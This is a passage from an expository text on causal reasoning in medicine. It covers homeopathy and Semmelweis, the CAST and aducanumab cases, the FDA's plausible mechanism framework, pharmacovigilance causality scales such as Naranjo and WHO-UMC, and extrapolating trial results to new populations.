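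Homeopathy is a harder case because many more trials have tested it. Homeopaths dilute a substance repeatedly and claim that the result still acts on the body. A common strength, 30C, means diluting the substance to one part in 100 thirty times. After about the twelfth dilution, the remedy probably doesn't contain any molecules of the original substance, so any effect would contradict a good deal of chemistry.

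Klaus Linde and colleagues nevertheless pooled 89 placebo-controlled trials in 1997 and found that the odds of improvement were about 2.5 times as high with homeopathy as with placebo. In 2005 Aijing Shang and colleagues compared 110 trials of homeopathy with 110 matched trials of conventional medicine. In both sets, smaller and lower-quality trials tended to report larger benefits. In the large, higher-quality trials, the odds of a bad outcome were 12% lower with homeopathy, a difference chance could easily explain, and 42% lower with conventional medicine.

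Critics replied that the result for homeopathy depended on which trials counted as large and good. The objection is reasonable, and the remaining trials were too few to exclude a modest benefit. The tr                    evidence alone might therefore leave the question open. Most scientists consider it settled, mainly because the remedies are often so diluted that no molecules of the original substance are likely to remain. If they are right that homeopathy doesn't work, its positive trials also show how easily placebo-controlled trials can mislead.

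### Semmelweis and the wrong kind of confidence

Viennese doctors who rejected Semmelweis's conclusion about childbed fever also thought they were defending established science. The hospital admitted women to its two clinics on alternating days, so the day a woman went into labour largely determined which clinic she entered. Medical students, who also dissected corpses, trained in the first clinic, and midwives trained in the second. In May 1847 Semmelweis made the students wash their hands in a chlorine solution.

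| Year | First clinic (students) | Second clinic (midwives) |
|---|---|---|
| 1846, before handwashing | 459 deaths in 4,010 births (11.4%) | 105 deaths in 3,754 births (2.8%) |
| 1848, the first full year of handwashing | 45 deaths in 3,556 births (1.3%) | 43 deaths in 3,219 births (1.3%) |

Most doctors thought childbed fever had many causes, including bad air, the weather and the patient's constitution. A single cause carried invisibly on a doctor's hands seemed unlikely. The Danish obstetrician Carl Levy doubted that enough matter could stay around the students' fingernails to kill anyone. His argument would have been good if the matter had been an ordinary poison, but bacteria multiply, and nobody knew then that they were the cause.

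Deaths in the first clinic fell ninefold, and the gap between the clinics disappeared. Deaths in the second clinic also fell by about half, so the critics could fairly say that epidemics come and go. But a doctor who began by giving Semmelweis a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right could remain doubtful only by supposing that something else had changed in the first clinic at about the same time. Bad air could not explain the original gap, because the clinics were next to each other.

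Semmelweis had some mechanistic evidence. His colleague Jakob Kolletschka died in 1847 after a student's knife cut him during an autopsy, and his body showed changes like those in the women who had died of childbed fever. Many doctors gave this little weight because they did not think a person could catch it from a corpse.

Hill's caution about plausibility applies here, because the critics relied on the biology of their day. But their theory was also much weaker than the one that counts against Leibovici's result. The principle that causes come before their effects has survived a great deal of testing, whereas the bad-air theory could not explain the difference between two neighbouring clinics. Before rejecting a result as implausible, a reviewer should therefore ask how well the theory behind the rejection explains the other evidence.

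### Antiarrhythmic drugs and aducanumab

Doctors have also accepted causal claims too readily because the mechanism seemed right. CAST, which found that encainide and flecainide raised the death rate instead of lowering it, is the standard example. The investigators' final report divided the deaths by cause:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
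| Arrhythmia or cardiac arrest | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart disease | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |

Most of the extra deaths were of the kind doctors had expected the drugs to prevent. The drugs suppress extra beats by slowing electrical signals across the heart. In muscle damaged by a heart attack, a slowed signal can circle back and start a fatal rhythm. The doctors' account of the mechanism had left out or underestimated this risk. The extra beats may also have been partly a sign of how badly the heart was damaged, in which case suppressing them would not have repaired the damage.

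The investigators then tested a third drug, moricizine, which had not yet shown the same harm. In the first two weeks, 17 of 665 patients taking the drug died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 patients not taking it.

Aducanumab is a less clear failure. It is an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In 2019 its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials because an interim analysis predicted they would fail. When the remaining data came in, patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo, but the other trial found no benefit. None of the FDA's outside advisers voted to accept the positive trial as primary evidence that the drug worked.

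The FDA still granted accelerated approval in 2021 because it considered the reduction in plaques reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Jones and colleagues cite Sung and Holman's observation that this decision relied largely on mechanistic evidence, although that evidence seemed weak. Biogen gave up the drug in 2024, before finishing the trial meant to confirm the benefit, and said its decision was unrelated to safety or effectiveness.

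The case for aducanumab left out that plaques are only loosely related to symptoms. Many older people have plaques without dementia, and by the time memory fails, a patient has already lost nerve cells that clearing plaques won't bring back. Some earlier drugs had also reduced amyloid without slowing the disease. Aducanumab caused brain swelling, visible on scans, in about 35% of patients on the high dose, compared with 3% on placebo.

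But the amyloid theory may not be wrong. In a large trial, a later antibody, lecanemab, slowed decline by 27%, or 0.45 points on an 18-point scale. Removing amyloid may therefore help a little. Scans of aducanumab patients could show that plaques had gone, but not whether the patients would benefit enough to justify the risks.

### What selected cases can settle

These cases show that people can go wrong both by trusting plausibility and by ignoring it. They can't show how often either happens, because people remember the surprising cases. If doctors reject 1,000 implausible claims and one turns out to be true, medical students will hear about that one rather than the 999 that were correctly rejected. Similarly, a drug that worked as its designers expected is of little use as a warning against trusting plausibility.

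To measure how reliable plausibility is, researchers would need a list of claims, ratings of how plausible each seemed at the time, and good later evidence about which were true. Nobody seems to have done this for medicine as a whole. True claims that doctors rejected would be especially hard to count, since researchers seldom test claims they think are impossible.

In 2013 Vinay Prasad and colleagues examined 363 articles that tested established medical practices, and judged that 146 of them (40%) contradicted the practice. Most of these practices presumably had a plausible rationale, but the count doesn't separate those that relied on a mechanism from those that relied on weak comparisons. Researchers also choose to test practices they already doubt, so 40% is probably too high for medicine in general.

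Eric Minikel and colleagues reported in 2024 that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to get from clinical trials to approval if human genetics linked their target to the disease. Such genetic evidence is evidence about a mechanism, and it clearly helps to predict success. But only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market, so most drugs with genetic support still fail. Some fail for commercial reasons, so approval is an imperfect measure of whether a mechanism was right.

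### Reinforced reasoning

If a plausible mechanism raises the probability that a treatment works but often misleads, it may be most useful when combined with a comparative study. Solomon, however, thinks that mechanisms only suggest which treatments to try, and that comparative studies alone provide evidence that a treatment works. Auker‐Howlett and Wilde (2019), in *Reinforced reasoning in medicine*, reply that her argument shows at most that reasoning from a mechanism cannot justify a treatment on its own. They use "reinforced reasoning" to mean inference from both a correlation and evidence of the underlying mechanism.

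Their example is the hepatitis C drug peginterferon, which is interferon attached to a large polymer. Ordinary interferon leaves the body so quickly that patients who take three doses a week spend two days with too little of it to matter, while the virus keeps multiplying. The polymer protects the drug from enzymes that would break it down and makes the molecule bigger, so the kidneys remove it more slowly. But a bigger molecule may bind less well to its receptor, and nobody could tell from the mechanism alone whether that would outweigh the benefit of staying in the body longer.

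A review of 27 trials found that significantly more patients on peginterferon cleared the virus, but rated every trial at high risk of bias. The only blinded trial found no advantage. Auker‐Howlett and Wilde argue that the trials nevertheless measured the overall effect, and that the mechanism made it less likely that bias had produced the result.

The earlier figures show how a mechanism could strengthen a conclusion without being enough to establish it. Suppose the mechanism makes it 80% probable that peginterferon is better, and the trials together have a likelihood ratio of 3.5. The trials alone would raise the probability from 50% to 78%. Trials and mechanism together would raise it to 93%, provided that the errors in the two kinds of evidence are unrelated.

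However, this argument weakens as the trials get worse. If half of such evidence were positive regardless of the truth, the likelihood ratio would fall to about 1.7. The combined probability would still be 87%, but nearly all the confidence would come from the mechanism, which Auker‐Howlett and Wilde agree cannot establish the overall effect. Their case therefore depends on the trials being informative despite their flaws. There is some reason to think they were, since investigators measured success with a blood test for the virus, which unblinded doctors would find harder to distort than a patient's report of feeling better.

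### The plausible mechanism pathway

Some genetic diseases have too few patients for a randomised trial. In November 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and Vinay Prasad, a senior FDA official, proposed a "plausible mechanism pathway" for treatments made for such patients. According to AABB's *FDA Leaders Propose New Regulatory Pathway for Bespoke Therapies* (2025), they gave the example of a newborn with carbamoyl-phosphate synthetase 1 deficiency, an inherited disease in which the body cannot clear ammonia properly. Doctors treated the child, KJ Muldoon, with a gene-editing therapy made to correct his own mutation.

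The agency followed this with draft guidance in February 2026, FDA's *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026). In its press release, FDA listed what a developer should do:

- identify the abnormality that causes the disease
- show that the therapy targets this abnormality or a closely connected biological pathway
- use good data on what happens to untreated patients
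- confirm that the therapy reached or edited its target
- for traditional approval, show an improvement in patients' outcomes, in the course of the disease, or in a biomarker (a biological measurement) already known to predict benefit

Despite its name, the framework still requires a comparison as well as a plausible mechanism. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances A "Plausible Mechanism" Framework For Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) explains that the draft keeps the existing legal standard of substantial evidence and creates no new pathway. *From prophylactic mRNA vaccines against viral infections to therapeutic applications* describes how developers can use an option already in that standard, a single investigation plus confirmatory evidence. The comparison is mainly with the known course of the disease in untreated patients instead of a randomised control group.

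Comparing treated children with the usual course of the untreated disease can be convincing when that course is predictable. If 90% of untreated children become severely ill within a year and three treated children all stay well, the probability of this happening without an effect is 1 in 1,000. If only half of untreated children become ill, it is 1 in 8. Both figures assume that the treated children would have had the same risk as untreated children if they had not been treated. ISPE (2026), an international society of pharmacoepidemiologists, suggested adding a request for contemporary data on untreated patients to the guidance. That would help, because better general care alone may have improved children's outcomes over the past ten years.

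Patient groups have a different complaint, according to Friends of Cancer Research's *US FDA’s Plausible Mechanism Framework May Exclude Patients It Aims To Help*. They want the framework to cover treatments that slow a disease, as well as those with dramatic effects. This is reasonable, but a modest slowing is the hardest result to tell apart from ordinary variation between patients.

Others worry that the FDA will apply the framework too widely. Penn LDI's *Refining FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026) sets out comments by Holly Fernandez Lynch and Steven Joffe, who support the framework for treatments designed for one or a few people. They point out that in the draft the FDA asks developers to justify not running a randomised trial, while Makary and Prasad described the pathway in their article as "also available for common diseases". Fernandez Lynch and Joffe fear that extending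 it could inappropriately lower the agency's standards. They also object that the FDA announced the policy in a journal article, contrary to its own rules on issuing guidance.

Their worry about common diseases seems justified. The cause of a single-gene disease is often much better established than the role of extra heartbeats or amyloid was, and common diseases usually have enough patients for a trial. *Do the math*, a paper that welcomes the framework, distinguishes whether a biological story makes sense from whether the treatment produced the outcome, and calls for more rigorous ways to answer the second question.

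The FDA is also giving mechanistic evidence a clearer role in ordinary drug approval. Its June 2026 draft guidance on evidence of effectiveness includes mechanistic information among the kinds of evidence that may confirm a single pivotal trial, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). This is close to reinforced reasoning if the trial is good enough to measure the overall effect.

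A further draft, FDA's *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026), followed in October. It would let developers add new versions of an approved gene-editing therapy, each designed for a different mutation. Akin's *FDA Focuses On Individualized Gene Therapy Development* (2026) explains that most new versions within agreed limits would need only laboratory data, with the original patients providing the clinical evidence. The FDA would still expect clinical data unless the relationship between laboratory results and patients' outcomes was well understood and predictable. Developers would therefore rely on mechanistic reasoning for each new version, but only after a related version had worked in patients.

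The FDA labels both the February and October documents as drafts not for implementation, and asked for comments on the October draft by 27 November 2026. BioSpace's *Post-Makary, new rare disease framework faces fresh uncertainty* reports that the framework's future was put in doubt when Makary and Prasad left the agency, around the time of a workshop on it in May. The October draft suggests that the FDA is continuing with the idea.

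## How pharmacovigilance scales judge a single case

When a patient develops a rash after a week of antibiotics, the doctor wants to know whether the drug caused it. The antibiotic may cause rashes in some people without having caused this one, since infections cause rashes too. To be certain, the doctor would have to know what would have happened to the same patient over the same week without the drug, which nobody can observe.

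Population studies give a first estimate of the chance that a drug caused a particular patient's event. In CAST, if the two groups were otherwise alike, the drugs caused at least 37 of the 63 deaths among treated patients, so a death picked at random from the 63 had at least a 59% chance of being due to them. If semaglutide doubles the risk of NAION, there is at least a 50% chance that it caused the condition in a patient who develops it while taking the drug. These figures are averages, so they can be wrong for a particular patient, as 59% would be far too high for one who had died in a car crash.

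Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines for harm, especially after they go on sale. It relies heavily on reports of single cases. For each case, assessors judge how likely it is that the drug caused the harm, often using a standard questionnaire or set of categories.

### Stopping the drug and giving it again

Dechallenge means stopping the drug and seeing whether the harm goes away, and rechallenge means giving it again and seeing whether the harm comes back. Both compare the same patient at different times.

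Restarting a drug (rechallenge) is usually much more informative than stopping it (dechallenge). Suppose that 90% of rashes caused by a drug clear within a week of stopping it, but so do 60% of rashes caused by a passing infection. The likelihood ratio is only 1.5, so if there was an even chance that the drug was responsible, seeing the rash clear raises that probability to 60%. Suppose the doctor then restarts the drug, and that the rash returns in 80% of patients if the drug caused it and in 5% by coincidence if it did not. A second rash raises the probability from 60% to 96%, while no second rash lowers it to 24%.

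Neither dechallenge nor rechallenge works for harms that can't be reversed, such as death or permanent blindness. Dechallenge results are also misleading if doctors start another treatment at the same time. Doctors can rarely justify a rechallenge after a serious reaction.

### The ten questions of the Naranjo scale

The best-known questionnaire comes from Naranjo, Busto and colleagues (1981), in *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions*. An assessor answers ten questions and adds up the points, with "do not know" always scoring 0:

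| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Are there previous conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 |
| 2. Did the event appear after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 |
| 3. Did it improve when the patient stopped the drug or received a specific antagonist? | +1 | 0 |
| 4. Did it reappear when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 |
| 5. Could other causes on their own have produced it? | −1 | +2 |
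| 6. Did it reappear when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 |
| 7. Did tests find the drug in the blood or other fluids at toxic concentrations? | +1 | 0 |
| 8. Did it get worse with a higher dose, or better with a lower one? | +1 | 0 |
| 9. Did the patient have a similar reaction to the same or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 |
| 10. Did objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 |

A total of 9 or more makes the reaction definite, 5 to 8 probable, 1 to 4 possible, and 0 or less doubtful.

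A recent case shows how the scoring works. Alemayehu, Weldemedhn and colleagues (2026), in *Probable amoxicillin-associated DRESS syndrome with respiratory manifestations*, describe a 23-year-old Ethiopian woman who took the antibiotic amoxicillin for a throat infection. On the seventh day she developed a rash, followed by fever, a swollen face and trouble breathing. She stopped the drug on the ninth day and soon recovered. Her doctors diagnosed probable DRESS (drug reaction with eosinophilia and systemic symptoms), a delayed allergic reaction that can damage the organs. An assessor could score her case like this:

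- Other doctors had reported the reaction: +1
- It began after she took the drug: +2
- It improved after she stopped: +1
- No other cause explained it: +2
- Blood tests and a chest X-ray confirmed it: +1

The other five questions score nothing, so the total is 7 and the reaction is probable.

A stricter assessor could reach a different verdict from the same facts. The doctors started steroids the day after she stopped amoxicillin, so the steroids may explain her improvement. They also couldn't test for some infections that might have caused a similar illness. If the assessor answers "do not know" to the questions about improvement and other causes, the total drops to 4, which rates as only "possible".

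The weights are also hard to defend. If the woman had taken amoxicillin again without a reaction, the first assessor would have subtracted one point, leaving 6, and still called the reaction probable. But given the figures for the rash, that result would make it much more likely than not that something other than amoxicillin was responsible.

The form has no question about how the drug produced the harm. Five questions compare the patient's condition at different times, by asking about stopping the drug, restarting it, taking a placebo, changing the dose and earlier exposure. They are worth up to 6 of the 13 available points. The question about previous reports uses evidence from other patients, and the one about other causes addresses rival explanations. Toxic concentrations are the clearest mechanistic evidence on the list, because they show that enough of the drug reached the body to do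 harm, but they add only one point. An assessor also needs to know something about how a drug acts to choose a specific antagonist for it.

Because the scale leaves out mechanism, it gives two points to any event that came after the drug, however soon. According to Alemayehu and colleagues, DRESS usually develops two to six weeks after a person starts the drug, but this woman's rash appeared after seven days, and she had never taken amoxicillin before. An immunologist would want to know whether her immune system could have responded so quickly. The 12 cases in their review, including hers, began between three days and five weeks after the first dose, so the timing isn't unprecedented. But only five of the 12 patients had taken amoxicillin without another suspect drug.

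### Pharmacology in the WHO-UMC categories

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden offers a system without points, which it developed with national centres in the World Health Organization's drug monitoring programme. Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *The use of the WHO-UMC system for standardised case causality assessment* gives these criteria for the four main categories:

| Category | Timing | Other causes | After stopping the drug |
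|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible | Disease or other drugs cannot explain the event | The response makes pharmacological or pathological sense |
| Probable | Reasonable | Unlikely to explain it | The response is clinically reasonable |
| Possible | Reasonable | Could also explain it | Information may be missing or unclear |
| Unlikely | Makes a link improbable | Provide plausible explanations | No criterion |

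Two further categories cover reports with too little information.

To be rated "certain", an event must also be "definitive pharmacologically or phenomenologically", meaning that it is either a recognised effect of the drug's pharmacology or an objective and specific medical disorder. One of the centre's examples is grey baby syndrome, a dangerous reaction in newborns to the antibiotic chloramphenicol. If the rest of the evidence isn't convincing, assessors may also ask for a satisfactory rechallenge, in which the patient takes the drug again. An event that is not definitive cannot be rated certain, even if it returns on rechallenge.

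The two systems can therefore rate the same case differently. If the Ethiopian woman's illness had returned on a second course of amoxicillin, her Naranjo score would have risen from 7 to 9, which classifies the reaction as definite. A WHO-UMC assessor would first have to decide whether DRESS was specific enough to count as definitive, and would rate the reaction as probable if it was not.

The top category also draws on knowledge of mechanisms through its requirement for "plausible" timing. This requires a positive argument from pharmacology or pathology that the drug was involved, whereas "probable" requires only "reasonable" timing, which covers anything that isn't unreasonable. The centre gives previous knowledge a smaller role because the system is meant to detect unknown reactions. This is a good reason, since a new kind of harm will often have no known mechanism. Reye's syndrome would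 have been easy to miss under a stricter rule, because nobody could explain how aspirin contributed to it.

Assessors consider mechanisms more fully once they have several similar reports. Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Clinical assessment* explains that the centre then applies Bradford Hill's viewpoints, including plausibility and coherence, to the whole series.

### Events after vaccination

Vaccines make single cases harder to judge. A vaccine is usually a single injection or a short series, so nobody can stop it after harm appears, and a rechallenge is possible only if another dose is due. Coincidences are also common because health services vaccinate so many infants. Suppose an illness strikes one in 1,000 infants at a random time in their first year. If a million infants each receive three doses that year, about 58 will fall ill within a week of a dose even if the vaccine is harmless.

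A WHO advisory committee commissioned experts to develop a standard tool for telling coincidental events after vaccination from real reactions to the vaccine (Tozzi et al., 2013). Assessors first confirm the diagnosis and identify the vaccine. They then work through a checklist, and an algorithm uses their answers to suggest a classification. The checklist covers other possible causes, errors in giving the vaccine and existing evidence that the vaccine can cause the event. It also includes biological plausibility, which the Naranjo scale leaves out.

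This makes sense when the assessor can make so few comparisons within the patient. But it could lead assessors to dismiss a real reaction that biologists don't yet understand. The procedure reduces this danger by classifying an event with plausible timing as indeterminate instead of coincidental when there is too little evidence either way. Investigators can then look for similar cases.

WHO has also turned the procedure into software, which is available in six languages according to WHO's *Causality assessment of an adverse event following immunization (AEFI)* (2019). Software can apply the algorithm without mistakes, but a person still has to decide whether another illness explains the event.

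### Whether assessors agree, and whether they are right

Naranjo and colleagues designed their scale mainly because experts disagreed so much. They took 63 suspected reactions at random from 335 that medical journals published in 1978 and asked two physicians and four pharmacists to judge them independently. The assessors first used conventional definitions of definite, probable, possible and doubtful. Six weeks later they judged the same cases with the scale.

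The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people each choose 80% of cases at random to call probable and call the rest possible, they will agree on 68% of cases on average. Agreement on 84% of cases would then give a kappa of 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

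| What Naranjo and colleagues compared | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of assessors using conventional definitions | 41–57% | 0.21–0.37 |
| Pairs of assessors using the scale | 83–92% | 0.69–0.86 |
| Each assessor using the scale twice, four months apart | 80–97% | 0.64–0.95 |
| Each assessor's conventional verdict with their first verdict on the scale | 36–67% | 0.17–0.47 |

Kappa doubled between the first two rows. The study had no control group that judged the cases again with the old definitions, so practice may explain some of the improvement. But the researchers shuffled the cases each time, and practice alone seems unlikely to have had so large an effect. Assessors disagreed most about whether other causes could explain the event, which is also where the strict and lenient readings of the Ethiopian case differ.

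The last row is more troubling because using the scale often changed an assessor's own verdict, and nothing in the study could show whether the new verdict was more accurate. Naranjo and colleagues admitted that no method could determine which events were truly drug reactions, and that assessors who agree "could also all be wrong". They therefore compared the scale with another questionnaire, whose scores correlated well with the scale's (0.82), and with the consensus of three experts, all authors of the scale.

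Assessors can agree closely because they all follow the same bad rule. If they blamed the drug whenever the patient's surname began with A to M, they would agree perfectly and have a kappa of 1. A scale that gives too much weight to timing would likewise lead every assessor to the same mistake.

Agreement may also be lower among people who did not help design a tool, since its designers know what they meant by each question. The developers of the Liverpool tool, a newer alternative to the Naranjo scale, had agreed closely when using it. Mouton, Mehta and colleagues were concerned that other assessors might agree less, so they set up a randomised comparison of the tool with the WHO-UMC system, using four independent assessors in Cape Town. WHO says that a 2017 study of the vaccine procedure in India and Zimbabwe found "realistic agreement" between assessors, but this phrase has no standard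 meaning.

A study by Um, Abuzgaia and Rieder comes closer to testing accuracy. They reviewed the charts of 924 patients with suspected drug reactions at a Canadian clinic and found 529 in which laboratory tests or other investigations supported or contradicted the diagnosis. They could compare these findings with the results of the Naranjo and Liverpool tools. The findings are a better standard than expert opinion, but allergy tests can be wrong too, and the 395 patients without such findings may have been harder to judge.

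Counting every verdict from "possible" upwards as positive sets a low threshold. On the Naranjo scale, an event gets two points for following the drug and loses one for having another possible cause, which leaves one point, enough for a verdict of "possible". A doctor who uses the scale this way should expect to miss few real reactions, but also to get a positive verdict for most patients who never had one.

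### E-Synthesis

Naranjo scores are not probabilities, and the difference between 4 and 5 has no fixed meaning. Bayesian methods can produce probabilities, but *Evaluation of inter-rater agreement between three causality assessment methods used in pharmacovigilance* reports that fewer people accept them because the calculations are complex. De Pretis, Landes and Osimani (2019), in *E-Synthesis*, propose a Bayesian method that combines trials, observational studies, case reports and laboratory work. It estimates the probability that a drug causes a harm in a population, not the probability that it caused the harm in a single patient.

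The method uses six indicators of causation, which De Pretis and colleagues adapted from Hill's viewpoints:

- changing the drug changes how often the harm occurs
- the drug and the harm are correlated
- larger doses go with more harm
- harm rises steeply with the dose
- a mechanism runs from the drug to the harm
- the timing is right

They treat the first indicator, difference-making, as conclusive evidence that the drug causes the harm. They also assume that a drug can cause a harm only through some mechanism. But a mechanism can exist without causing the harm, because another process may block or cancel it. They assign a probability of 0.5 to finding such a mechanism when the drug is not a cause.

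That figure limits what laboratory evidence can achieve. A mechanism is certain to exist if the drug is a cause, and has a 50% chance of existing if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 2. If the drug had a 1% chance of being a cause, proof of a mechanism would raise this to

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 1.98%

De Pretis and colleagues tried the method on whether paracetamol causes asthma. They included laboratory reports on two possible mechanisms. In one, the body turns paracetamol into a substance that leads to inflammation in the airways. In the other, paracetamol uses up glutathione, which helps protect the airways. They then added a selection of comparative studies:

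| Starting probability | After the mechanistic evidence | After all the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.98% | 72% |
| 0.5% | 0.99% | 56% |
| 0.1% | 0.20% | 20% |

The mechanistic evidence had almost its maximum effect and still left the claim very improbable. A trial that found no significant difference between paracetamol and ibuprofen then lowered the probability in the first row. One cohort study of mothers and children had a much larger effect than the mechanistic evidence, raising that probability from 0.7% to 15%. De Pretis and colleagues chose the studies and probabilities to illustrate the method, so the final figures aren't estimates of the real risk.

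The assumed 0.5 reflects the worry that people can find a mechanism for almost anything. If only one in ten drugs that do not cause a harm had such a mechanism, proof of one would raise a 1% probability to about 9%. People who disagree about the value of mechanistic evidence could therefore try to measure that proportion.

Abdin, Auker-Howlett and colleagues (2019), in *Reviewing the Mechanistic Evidence Assessors E-Synthesis and EBM+*, applied both methods to laboratory findings about amoxicillin and DRESS. The findings increased the probability that the drug can cause the reaction under E-Synthesis, and supported the existence of a mechanism under EBM+. Researchers have proposed, for example, that drugs attach to the body's own proteins, which the immune system then attacks, or that they bind directly to receptors on immune cells.

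This laboratory work supports the general claim that amoxicillin can cause DRESS, but it does little to show whether the drug did so in the Ethiopian woman. The same mechanisms could operate in anyone who takes amoxicillin, including patients whose rashes come from an infection. Once an assessor accepts the general claim, more work of this kind won't settle her case.

### What single cases mean for the two requirements

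An assessor can call a reaction definite on the Naranjo scale without knowing its mechanism. Even the WHO-UMC system's top category does not strictly require a known mechanism, because a sufficiently specific disorder can qualify instead. If these judgments are justified, researchers do not need to identify a mechanism to attribute a single case of harm to a drug.

A defender of the Russo-Williamson thesis can reply that the scales only sort reports. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre says they cannot prove a connection between drug and event or turn uncertainty into certainty. Williamson could also argue that if a harm stops when the drug is withdrawn and returns when the drug is restarted, this is evidence that some mechanism exists, just as he argues for very good trials. However, this would add nothing to the assessor's reasons.

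Mechanistic evidence can add a lot when it comes from the patient. In the lymphocyte toxicity assay, which is still investigational, researchers expose the patient's immune cells to the suspected drug and measure how many survive. Dhir, Kular and colleagues (2021), in *DRESS induced by amoxicillin-clavulanate in two pediatric patients*, used the assay to support the diagnosis in two children. Like a rechallenge, it tests the response to another exposure, but without the danger of giving the patient the drug again. However, a reaction in isolated cells may not match what happened in the body.

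Sometimes a physical trace is almost conclusive. Indinavir, an early HIV drug, can crystallise in the urine and form kidney stones. If a laboratory finds that a patient's stone consists of indinavir, doctors can tell where it came from without stopping or restarting the drug. Yet on the Naranjo scale, the case might get one point for previous reports, two for timing, two for the lack of another cause and one for objective evidence, for a total of 6. That is one point less than the lenient assessor gave the woman with the rash.

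## Carrying a causal finding to a new population

Doctors also have to reason from a population to a patient before treatment begins. They may have an excellent trial of a drug, but their patient was not in it and may be older or sicker than the participants, or live in another country. A study has external validity if its causal finding also holds for people outside it. Philosophers use the term "extrapolation" for the inference that a finding holds beyond the people studied.

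Trials often leave out people who will later receive the treatment. *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* (Howick, Glasziou and Aronson, 2013) reports that some trials exclude up to 90% of the patients who might have taken part. The arthritis drug benoxaprofen worked in trials of people aged 18 to 65 but killed some elderly patients when doctors began prescribing it.

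A trial's average result can mislead even about the people who took part. In the European Carotid Surgery Trial, an operation on narrowed neck arteries appeared to increase deaths slightly. When Peter Rothwell looked only at the patients with severely narrowed arteries, he found that the operation helped them.

### Adjusting for who is in the population

Suppose that a treatment helps 10 in every 100 people under 65 but only 2 in every 100 older people:

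| Age | Recover if treated | Recover if untreated | Share of the trial | Share of the new population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 50% | 40% | 80% | 30% |
| 65 and over | 32% | 30% | 20% | 70% |

The average effect in the trial will be 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 extra recoveries per 100 people. In the new population it should be 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4, about half as large, although the treatment works equally well for people of the same age in both places.

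Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim call the general rule a transport formula. In its simplest form it is

P*(y|do(x)) = Σz P(y|do(x),z)P*(z)

Here y is recovery, x is whether people receive the treatment, and z is their age group. P is a probability in the trial, and P* is a probability in the new population. As in front-door adjustment, do(x) means setting x for everyone. If everyone in the new population received the treatment, 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 32% = 37.4% would recover. If no one received it, 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 30% = 33% would recover. The difference is the same 4.4 percentage points.

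The formula uses only the mix of ages from the new population. It assumes that treated people of the same age would do equally well in both places, and that untreated people of the same age would too. Randomisation does not support this assumption, because it makes the two halves of the trial alike but does not make the participants any more like people outside the trial.

If half the younger people in the new population take another medicine that blocks the treatment, the effect in that group falls from 10 to 5 per 100, and the overall effect falls to 2.9. Researchers could add the other medicine to z, but only if they suspected it mattered and the trial included people who took it. For benoxaprofen, researchers had no figure from the trials to enter for patients over 65.

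Anyone applying a finding to a new population also has to decide which measure of the effect stays the same when the underlying risk changes. A drug that prevents a third of deaths saves four people in 100 where 12 would have died, but only one in 100 where three would have. Someone who assumed it would save four in 100 in the second population too would predict four times the actual benefit.

A second trial in the new population could test these assumptions, but it would also make the extrapolation unnecessary. Without one, researchers need another reason to think the treatment will act the same way there, and many philosophers think knowledge of mechanisms provides it.

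### Support factors

Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher of science, uses the term "support factors" for the other conditions a cause needs in order to work, such as the oxygen a struck match needs to light. She illustrates the problem of carrying a finding to a new population with a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. The programme gave mothers advice and young children extra food, health care and monthly weighing. According to Howick and colleagues, severe malnutrition fell by at least a third among children aged six months to two years. A similar project in Bangladesh had little or no effect.

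The children's biology was probably much the same in both places, but their households differed. Families in Bangladesh often replaced other food with the project's food instead of adding to it. Men did the shopping, and in many homes the mother-in-law ran the kitchen, so teaching the mother changed little.

Suppose the programme helps a child only if the mother controls what the child eats and the family treats the food as extra. If both conditions hold for 60% of children in one place and 5% in another, the programme can help at most those shares. Support factors like these therefore belong in z, but a trial may never record them. If every mother in the trial already controlled her child's diet, researchers could not learn from its data that this mattered. They would have to think about how the food gets from the project to the child.

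Rocca and Anjum count such conditions as causes in their own right, and think people should by default expect an effect to vary with context. This default is sensible for social programmes but seems too pessimistic for a drug like aspirin, which has relieved headaches in very different countries.

### Steel's comparative process tracing

Researchers can use support factors to decide what to look for, but not to tell whether two mechanisms are similar enough. According to *Models and mechanisms*, any account of extrapolation from animals has to explain how it can work when the animal differs from humans in relevant ways, and how researchers can judge an animal suitable while knowing little about humans. Daniel Steel's method, comparative process tracing, is meant to explain both. Researchers first work out the mechanism in the animal, then compare it with the human mechanism at the stages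 where the two are most likely to differ.

His main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison from mould that causes liver cancer in rats much more readily than in mice. To find out which animal is the better guide to humans, researchers compared the stages:

1. The body converts the poison into a reactive substance. Mice, rats and humans all do this, and mice do it fastest.
2. The body makes the reactive substance harmless. Mice do this very effectively, but rats and humans don't.
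3. Whatever remains binds to DNA and causes mutations. Researchers found these mutations in live rats and in human cells in the laboratory.

Steel concludes that rats are the better model. If researchers had compared only the first stage, they would have had no reason to choose rats over mice.

He also suggests looking for bottlenecks, stages through which every route to the outcome must pass. If the poison can cause cancer only through the reactive substance, researchers need to know only how much of that substance forms and whether the later stages are alike, and they can skip comparing the earlier ones.

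### The extrapolator's circle

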